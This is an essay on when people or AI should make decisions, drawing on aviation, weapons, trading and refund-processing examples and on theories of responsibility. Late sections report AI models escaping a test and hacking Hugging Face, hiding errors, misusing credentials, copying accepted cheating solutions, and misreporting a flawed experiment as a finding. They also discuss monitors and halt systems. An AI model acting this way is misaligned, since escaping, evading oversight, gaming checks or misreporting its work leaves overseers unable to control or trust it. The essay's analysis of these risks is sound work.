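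*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon Web Services, warns that approval becomes reflexive when people must approve every action, but still calls for a person to decide on consequential operations such as financial transactions. A company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next, and relax approvals for one type of operation at a time if the record is good. Agreement between agent and reviewer should count for little in that record. If people approve 97% of requests without reading them, agreement will be high however the agent behaves, so the company would have to judge the agent by outcomes.

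After a series of outages, Amazon began to require a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. This need not contradict Brandwine, because a senior engineer who reads a complete change has more expertise and context than a user who sees one command in the middle of a task, at least until there are too many changes to read.

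The two positions partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to do some things without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement, and they support automatic checks alongside human ones. The two sides still disagree about how far a reviewer's catch rate can rise with better design. Anthropic's experiment tested only the ordinary permission request, which interrupts people during other work and shows them one command at a time. A fairer test of redesign would plant the same commands in batches of related changes, give the batches to rested reviewers with no other task, and count how many of the commands they stop.

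## What if there is no time for a human to decide?

Giving a rested reviewer a batch of related changes works only if the changes can wait, and some decisions cannot. When a fighter jet is diving towards a hillside, approval to pull up is useless if it comes a few seconds later.

### The time budget

The time budget of a decision is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment when action still helps. It is shorter than the time until the harm occurs, because the action takes time. Suppose a jet is 2,000 metres above the ground, is descending at 200 metres a second and needs 600 metres to pull out of its dive. It would hit the ground in ten seconds, but the pilot has to start pulling up within seven.

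An approval gate works only if a person can respond in the time available. If a response takes 12 seconds and only seven are available, the gate blocks the action every time, however good the person's judgement is. The organisation has in effect decided not to act, perhaps without realising it. If the AI instead acts unless a person vetoes the action, every veto comes too late and the AI always acts. In practice, response times vary, so a gate fails in some cases and not others. If a reviewer answers within 30 seconds in 60% of cases, a gate with a 30-second limit can prevent at most 60% of the harm, and any queue lowers that share.

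Once the budget is too short for anyone, the organisation has to choose between acting on every warning and acting on none. Suppose a warning is correct with probability *p*. Acting on a correct warning prevents a loss *L*, and acting on a false one costs *C*. Acting on every warning is then better if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If failing to act on a correct warning does 50 times as much harm as acting on a false one, acting does less harm on average as long as more than one warning in 51 is correct. Automatic rescue often meets this condition easily, but automatic attack may not, because acting on a false alarm can kill as many people as missing a real threat.

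### Pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness, and that busy pilots can focus so much on a target that they forget the ground. An unconscious pilot cannot approve anything, so a system that waited for approval would fail when the pilot most needed help. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee from an allied country who passed out in a hard turn and survived because the software pulled the aircraft up.

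The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. These figures imply that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths, but they come from an organisation that promotes the system.

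Under the design rules described by Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The pilot in the example above would therefore have all seven seconds to act first. An earlier takeover would leave a wider safety margin, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose and about to climb. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system. They give up very little control, since hardly any pilot intends to hit the ground.

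### Opposite orders at Überlingen

Combining people and automation is harder when both give instructions. On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet collided with a Boeing cargo plane above Überlingen in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 people on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing, all of whom died. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates its instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

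The German accident investigator BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes the last minute before the collision. With 43 seconds left, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Flight International reported that, about 30 seconds before the collision, the controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at two o'clock, when it was at about ten o'clock. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

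The controller was working alone. Aviation Safety Network lists among the causes the air traffic company's years of tolerating one controller working at night while the other rested, and contradictory rules about TCAS. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the pilot's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

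Forty-three seconds was enough time to change altitude, but not to work out which of two instructions had priority. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if both had ignored it, because the controller had told only the Tupolev to descend.

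In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its rules to give TCAS instructions priority over a controller's. This made sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft within seconds, while the controller did not know which TCAS instructions the crews had received. The rule also saves time in later emergencies because the crew no longer has to decide which instruction to follow.

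### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Giving priority to an automatic system can also be deadly. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, Fox News reported. A third fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the plane. The Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which matches two out of eleven.

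People were formally in charge of the Patriot batteries. The system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to CNAS (2017), a report by an army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s. A Pentagon task force under the Defense Science Board (2005) investigated how crews used the system in Iraq. The task force found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot had been too autonomous and that crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

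The task force also thought that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. But if 40 American batteries shot down only nine missiles during the invasion, most crews were probably not under heavy attack and were following a protocol meant for a more urgent situation.

More time alone might not have saved the aircraft. The equipment for identifying friendly planes performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those planes, so a crew checking a target had little new evidence to use. A wrong label can also create false urgency. If the software classifies a plane as a missile, the crew believes it has only seconds to act, and so has a reason not to question the label.

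By the condition given earlier, firing in all eleven cases was better than never firing if the average incoming missile would have done more than about a fifth as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. But with a working link to the radar planes, the crews might have stopped the missiles and spared the aircraft.

### Deciding in advance

When people cannot judge each case in time, they can still authorise a class of actions beforehand. A ship's commander might allow its defences to fire automatically, for the next six hours, at incoming missiles within ten kilometres of the ship, but not at aircraft. Military rules of engagement, which state when forces may fire, can set such conditions. The commander may spend hours choosing the limits, and the software can then apply them in a fraction of a second.

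The commander gives up the chance to review each case. If the software mistakes a damaged airliner's behaviour for a missile's, the authorisation may cover firing at the plane even though the commander never would have. Narrower limits make such mistakes less likely but leave more real attacks unanswered.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) largely takes this approach. It requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

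Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical attacks or many weapons at once. The exemption covers only weapons that select objects, not people, as targets. The department thus allows more autonomy when time is short and the target is relatively easy to define.

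The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due in early September, but the department does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text still applies. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied forces, and asked what would reduce the risk if the department shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that a Senate committee voted in June to write the existing directive into law as part of the annual defence bill. If enacted, the provision would effectively override the president's order.

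### Defending a computer network

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems in cyberspace, where attacks can spread faster than people can read the alerts. In April 2026, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, which sells security services, described a move to AI-led defence overseen by people.

A company might want this if, for example, malicious software starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every minute. If an AI disconnects the first machine within ten seconds, the infection probably stops there. If an analyst has to approve the disconnection, 32 machines are infected after five minutes and 1,024 after ten. Acting late still helps, though less with every minute, whereas the jet's time budget has a sharp end.

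If the alarm is false, an employee whose laptop is disconnected might lose 20 minutes of work, while disconnecting the payment server would stop all sales. The company could therefore authorise the AI to disconnect laptops immediately but require approval for the server. A disconnected machine is also easy to reconnect, so disconnecting it first can give an analyst time to decide on something more permanent, such as wiping the disk.

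An attacker who learns what triggers a disconnection could imitate those signs and trick the AI into shutting down the company's network. Like a faulty trading program, the AI could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it. A limit of 50 automatic disconnections an hour would contain the damage, but it would also help an attacker who infected 500 machines at once. The company has to choose the limit without knowing which kind of attack will come.

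### A thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, raised the problem of review time on a much larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines information from satellites, drones, intelligence reports and other sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven identified high-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. After three weeks, the pace of American strikes had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

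Formally, this is a human-led structure, because commanders decide whether to strike. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that a human is always in the loop, but experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* fear that this oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapons and Maven only recommends targets. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

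A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. How much review each target could get depends on the number of reviewers, which is not public. For a rough sense of scale, about 200 people across the Pentagon worked on its programme to reduce civilian harm before the Trump administration cut it back, ProPublica reports. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the programme's team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, though a handful of positions returned during the war.

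The table assumes that one person checks each target and that every reviewer works 12 hours a day and does nothing else.

| Reviewers | Time per target if they check all 1,000 in one day | Time per target if they start 30 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Central Command's team after the cuts) | 43 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 10 (the same team before the cuts) | 7 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 18 hours |
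| 200 (the whole programme before the cuts) | 2.4 hours | 72 hours |

These are not estimates of the actual review. Analysts, lawyers and commanders also examine targets, and one check may cover several targets at the same site. The military may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. The figures do show that when a review starts can matter as much as the number of reviewers. Ten people who start a month early have more time per target than 200 who start on the first day.

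### The school in Minab

About an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. According to later reports, at least 123 of the dead were children.

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. But a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. News reports of a preliminary military inquiry, summarised by Just Security, attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that an analyst had written a note that the site was a school, but the people who selected the target missed the note.

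Press reports disagree about the role of AI. IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation blamed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven. Its *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that cuts to the civilian-harm staff also contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who held people responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

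These accounts are partly compatible. Some people may have left the wrong entry in the database, and nobody may have caught the error because others relied on Maven and did not check the entry again.

No published official finding settles the question. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings. Lawmakers demanded that month that the Pentagon release the findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not done so by November 26, O'Connor reports. The headline that the Pentagon "blames" AI goes too far, since it rests on officials' descriptions of an unpublished review.

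### Who set the deadline?

A diving jet must pull up before it hits the ground, and a ship under missile fire must respond before the missiles arrive. In Minab, the United States and Israel chose when to begin, and the school was in a fixed building, so nothing about it required a decision that morning. If the fence was visible by 2016, there were more than nine years in which to notice that the building was no longer part of the base.

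Militaries have reason to strike many targets quickly, because leaders go into hiding and mobile missile launchers move once an attack begins. At a Palantir event, a speaker quoted by Al-Monitor argued that cutting the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. But speed matters much less for a building, which will still be there the next day even if people have removed its contents. A military could strike moving targets at once and wait to strike fixed ones until someone had checked them against recent evidence.

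If each check takes 30 minutes, a thousand checks take 500 hours. That is one 12-hour shift for 42 people, or just over four days for ten people working the same shifts. Reviewers would also need evidence other than the entry that produced the target. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more AI for these checks. Software could compare every target with public maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to review, so that reviewers spend their time on the doubtful sites.

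An organisation that chooses its own pace can also decide in advance when to slow down. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it could have prompted a search for other outdated entries before the thousands of strikes that followed. It would also have given Iran time to recover. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what the speed achieves. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

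## What goes wrong when the AI leads?

Software fast enough to act in time can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone understands what is happening. The best-documented example involves a stock market program far simpler than today's AI.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in one program. The causes went back nine years, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American stock market regulator.

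The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without testing the feature again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old feature. When the market opened, the switch turned on that feature on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

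People had several chances to step in. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no alarms and lagged behind events. The program kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail in the same way.

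Requiring a person to approve each order would have been useless, because the program made roughly 1,500 trades a second. The SEC points to a much smaller human check that could have prevented the episode, a review of the installation by a second technician.

An automatic stop could also have contained it. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the program in about one second. But such a limit has to measure the right thing. Knight did have an automatic control on the price of orders, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders arrived before then. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement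 of a rule that requires brokers to have such safeguards.

### A five-second pause

An automatic stop did work in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager was using a program to sell E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts, then began to sell too, and then passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Under a 9% rule, sales grow from one minute to the next whenever total trading volume is more than about 11 times the program's own sales.

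The seller sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause worked without anyone fixing or even identifying the program.

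CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME is praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. Five seconds is too short for a manager to diagnose a crash, but it is plenty of time for other trading programs to react. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that official advisers agreed the pause had worked well but thought it might be too short after major news.

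Both programs followed a few fixed instructions. A modern AI might have recognised that a customer's order was already complete, or that the price had collapsed. But it can also take many more kinds of action, which makes it harder to choose a limit. A computer could compare the sum of money involved in Knight's mistake with a limit of $2 million, but no single number would reveal that an agent was sending customers misleading emails.

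### One mistake in every case

Even a slow AI can do widespread damage. Suppose the refund shop changes its 30-day limit to run from delivery instead of purchase, and 1,000 claims this month depend on the difference. Anyone who reads the new rule has a 10% chance of misreading it, and whoever misreads it gets all their affected claims wrong. The shop can divide the claims among ten clerks who each read the rule for themselves, or give them all to one AI with the same chance of misreading it.

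| | Ten clerks, 100 claims each | One AI, 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on average | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that every decision is right | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that more than half are wrong | About 1 in 6,800 | 10% |

The AI is more likely than the clerks to produce a perfect month and far more likely to produce a disastrous one. If the harm is proportional to the number of wrong refusals, the shop has no reason to prefer either arrangement. It should prefer the clerks if 1,000 wrong refusals would do more than ten times as much harm as 100, for example by leading to a lawsuit that closes the shop.

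Clerks who disagree also expose the problem, because customers with identical claims get different answers. But an auditor who checks a single claim handled by the AI will discover its misreading, and one correction will fix all later cases. If one clerk in ten has misread the rule, an auditor who checks ten claims at random still has a 35% chance of missing the error.

People's errors are not always independent either. If one manager trains all ten clerks and explains the rule wrongly, all ten will get it wrong, much as the Patriot crews in Iraq all learned to trust the same software.

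Running many agents also does not necessarily give an organisation independent decisions. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports that in a study by Sumer Vaid at Harvard, 94% of AI coding agents copied a cheating solution after seeing one that had been accepted. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six leading models, and the behaviour persisted on new problems. If ten refund agents can read one another's past decisions, one bad payment could become a precedent for all of them.

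### Can a second AI catch the error?

A second AI could review the first one's work without tiring or creating a queue. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 95% of 10,000 claims, and the shop sends a clerk every claim they disagree on.

| | The two AIs' errors are unrelated | The second AI repeats 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
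| Claims on which they agree | 90.5% | 96% |
| Claims that go to the clerk | 950 | 400 |
| Errors that both make, so that nobody looks | 25 | 300 |

The second pair lets through twelve times as many errors, but it looks better on a manager's dashboard because its AIs agree more often and take up less of the clerk's time.

Most current measurements concern a narrower problem, self-preference, which is a model's tendency to rate its own work too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other models did. Telling the models who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would achieve little. The models also favoured answers from their own family of models by about the same amount, which suggests that a shop should choose a reviewer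 from a different company. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks that combine images and text, although the bias was fairly low in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Better models may not stop AI judges from favoring their own output. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). Greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

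*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a less alarming explanation for models' apparent preference for their own answers. A model that gets a question wrong probably found it hard, and will then also struggle to judge other models' answers to it. The paper therefore compared how often a model votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for an equally wrong answer from another model. Uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four well-known earlier studies, and half of the results lost their statistical significance. This helps explain why AI reviewers fail, but it doesn't make the refund shop any safer, because a reviewer that approves a bad claim out of confusion does as much damage as one that approves it out of favouritism.

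Recent tests on office work point the same way. Hong found in November 2026 that current models preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of those tests, describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra gave the models so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human or AI reviewer who read only the write-up could easily accept that conclusion, because spotting the mistake would require checking the experiment's settings.

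A second AI can still be useful when it does a different job from the first. Anthropic's automated permission check, which stopped most of the planted dangerous commands, screened for danger, whereas the agent was trying to finish a task. Some useful checks don't need AI. The SEC noted that Knight had nothing to compare the orders leaving its program with the orders entering it. A few lines of ordinary code could have made that comparison and would not have shared the program's mistake.

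### Losing the practice to take over

If automatic checks fail, a person may have to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is a weak safeguard. She observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the system and take control when something unusual happens. This takes more skill than running it normally, but automation gives the operator less practice.

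The problem gets worse as the system improves. If the shop's AI passes one claim in 20 to the clerk, the clerk makes decisions every hour. If it passes one in 2,000, the clerk may wait days for a claim, which will probably be among the hardest. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, while their successors would not have. One remedy was to let operators control the system themselves for a short time each shift, and another was to give them practice on a simulator. Both cost money, and both look more wasteful the less often the system fails.

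Even a skilled person can take over badly after not following events for a few minutes. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Knight's technicians knew how to install and remove code, but they had to work out which code was at fault while the program was still trading.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some recent evidence on loss of skill. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video, and the doctor decides what to do about them. After its introduction, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor had its help. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months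 after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared periods before and after AI arrived, so something other than AI may have changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, which is lower than the rate before AI arrived. Lost skill could explain this lower rate only if the AI's help failed to make up for it. A heavier workload or healthier patients could explain part of both declines. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose much ability, although they could have got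 used to waiting for the AI to point things out.

The study is hard to use as an argument for keeping a person in charge, because the doctors were in charge throughout. If using the AI did weaken their skills, being in charge did not prevent it. Full automation would presumably give doctors even less practice, but a reviewer who mostly approves an AI's proposals may not get much either.

### Before anyone gives the order to stop

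An AI agent can also do things that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). These included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

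These cases involved unreleased models in training and testing, and without the total number of runs, a count of incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is. The cases do show that an agent may get around its controls. An approval gate is one such control, so it protects a payment system only if the agent has no other way to reach the money.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts output if it breaks down, so the default is to stop, as at an approval gate.

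The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. Before that, monitoring software has to detect a problem and people have to hear about it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that automatic classifiers continuously inspect the models' activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern.

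Suppose an alert takes the full 30 minutes, the team needs another 10 to decide, and the agent acts once every five seconds.

| Stage | Time | Actions the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| From first concern to alert | 30 minutes | 360 |
| From alert to decision | 10 minutes | 120 |
| From decision to halt | 35 seconds | 7 |

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, about four of these 487 actions would be irreversible, or about 3,900 across a thousand agents with the same fault. Making the halt instant would prevent hardly any of them, whereas sending the alert after three minutes instead of 30 would prevent about two thirds. Many alerts may well come faster than the 30-minute target. But the 30 minutes begin only once a concern has come to light, and an agent that hides its errors can delay that indefinitely.

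For the fastest systems, even the final stage is expensive. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds. When harm is easy to measure, a limit that stops the agent automatically is much better than a quick response to a human order.

### People fail too

Defenders of AI-led structures can reply that people caused much of the damage in these cases. A technician missed Knight's eighth server, and a person chose to let the Flash Crash program ignore price. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

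A fair comparison needs failure rates for people and AI on the same task, and only a few tasks have both. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86% of the planted dangerous commands, while the automated check let through 11%. At Anthropic, code written by agents was no more likely to need reversing than code written by people. On Epoch AI's office tasks, however, the best models in October 2026 met only 65% of the requirements for human staff, and Hong and colleagues write that someone would have had to reject or revise the work on every task. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it.

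Such rates don't show how large a failure can become. Suppose the refund shop handles 10,000 claims a month, and each wrong decision costs $60. Clerks who get 5% wrong cost it $30,000 a month. An AI that normally gets 2% wrong costs it $12,000, saving $18,000. But if a fault makes the AI get every claim wrong for a month, the shop loses $600,000. The AI is still cheaper on average if this happens in fewer than about one month in 33. If an automatic stop shuts the AI down after 1,000 wrong decisions and the shop repairs it, the AI is cheaper on average even if the fault occurs in almost one month in three.

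The chance of a disastrous month is much harder to estimate than the normal error rate, which can be measured from thousands of examples every month. An AI with a 3% chance of a disastrous month has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without one.

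## Who is answerable when an AI proposes and a human approves?

If the disastrous month comes, the refund shop will have thousands of angry customers, and somebody will have to answer to them. The obvious candidate is the clerk, if a clerk approved each refusal. Whether that is fair depends on what the clerk has to answer for and whether the clerk could have prevented the mistake.

### Explaining, taking the blame and putting things right

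Being answerable for a decision can mean having to explain it, deserving blame for it, or having to put it right. Different people may be answerable in each sense. Suppose a shop wrongly refuses a customer's claim for a $60 refund because its AI misread a date. Someone may have to tell the customer why the claim was refused, and perhaps only an engineer can explain why the AI misread the date. A manager who ignored complaints may deserve the blame. The shop owes the customer $60 even if nobody was at fault, and someone has to fix whatever caused the mistake.

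Blame has the strictest conditions. A clerk deserves it for approving a bad refusal only if they knew, or had a fair chance to find out, what the AI based its proposal on and where it tends to fail. They must also have had enough time to examine the claim, the competence to judge it, and the power to reject the proposal without risking a bonus or a job. A clerk who lacked any of these has at least a partial excuse. One who must clear 400 claims a day can fairly say there was no time to ring the warehouse, but the manager who set that target can't use the same excuse.

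### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some machines, nobody meets the conditions for blame. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the curtains, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, its maker is. The manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do.

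A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

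In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias dismisses the idea that a human approver could close the responsibility gap. He argues that the software is for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need it if an expert could check every diagnosis. The argument doesn't apply to the many organisations that now use AI alongside experts to save the experts' time. But wanting to save time also gives these organisations a reason not to let their experts examine each case properly.

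A better objection is that the number of errors can be predictable even when individual errors aren't. If tests show that the shop's AI gets 2% of claims wrong, the shop can expect about 200 wrong decisions in 10,000, though it can't know which ones. A manager who starts the system knowing this has chosen the risk and can answer for the choice. Matthias correctly replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but people routinely answer for risks they take knowingly.

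Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the gap looks smaller once the duties to pay, explain and take blame are separated. The shop can always pay the refund, and Matthias accepts that societies use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Explanation is harder because a neural network does not store what it has learned in a form that people can read. It may be harmless that nobody deserves blame for an error no reasonable person could have prevented. A case where someone could have looked for the fault and chose not to is more worrying.

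### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) share Matthias's concern but think good design can prevent the gap. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and defined it by two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed at this because it had only learned to look for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A refund AI that refused claims because their photographs were dark would fail in the same way, even if most dark photographs this month happened to come from fraudsters.

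Tracing means that one can follow the system's behaviour back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others may hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having decided to drink.

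The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for how it is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but there is still a gap in responsibility because nobody has both kinds of understanding. The refund shop would have the same gap if its engineers knew that the AI misreads dates but the clerk who signs the refusals did not.

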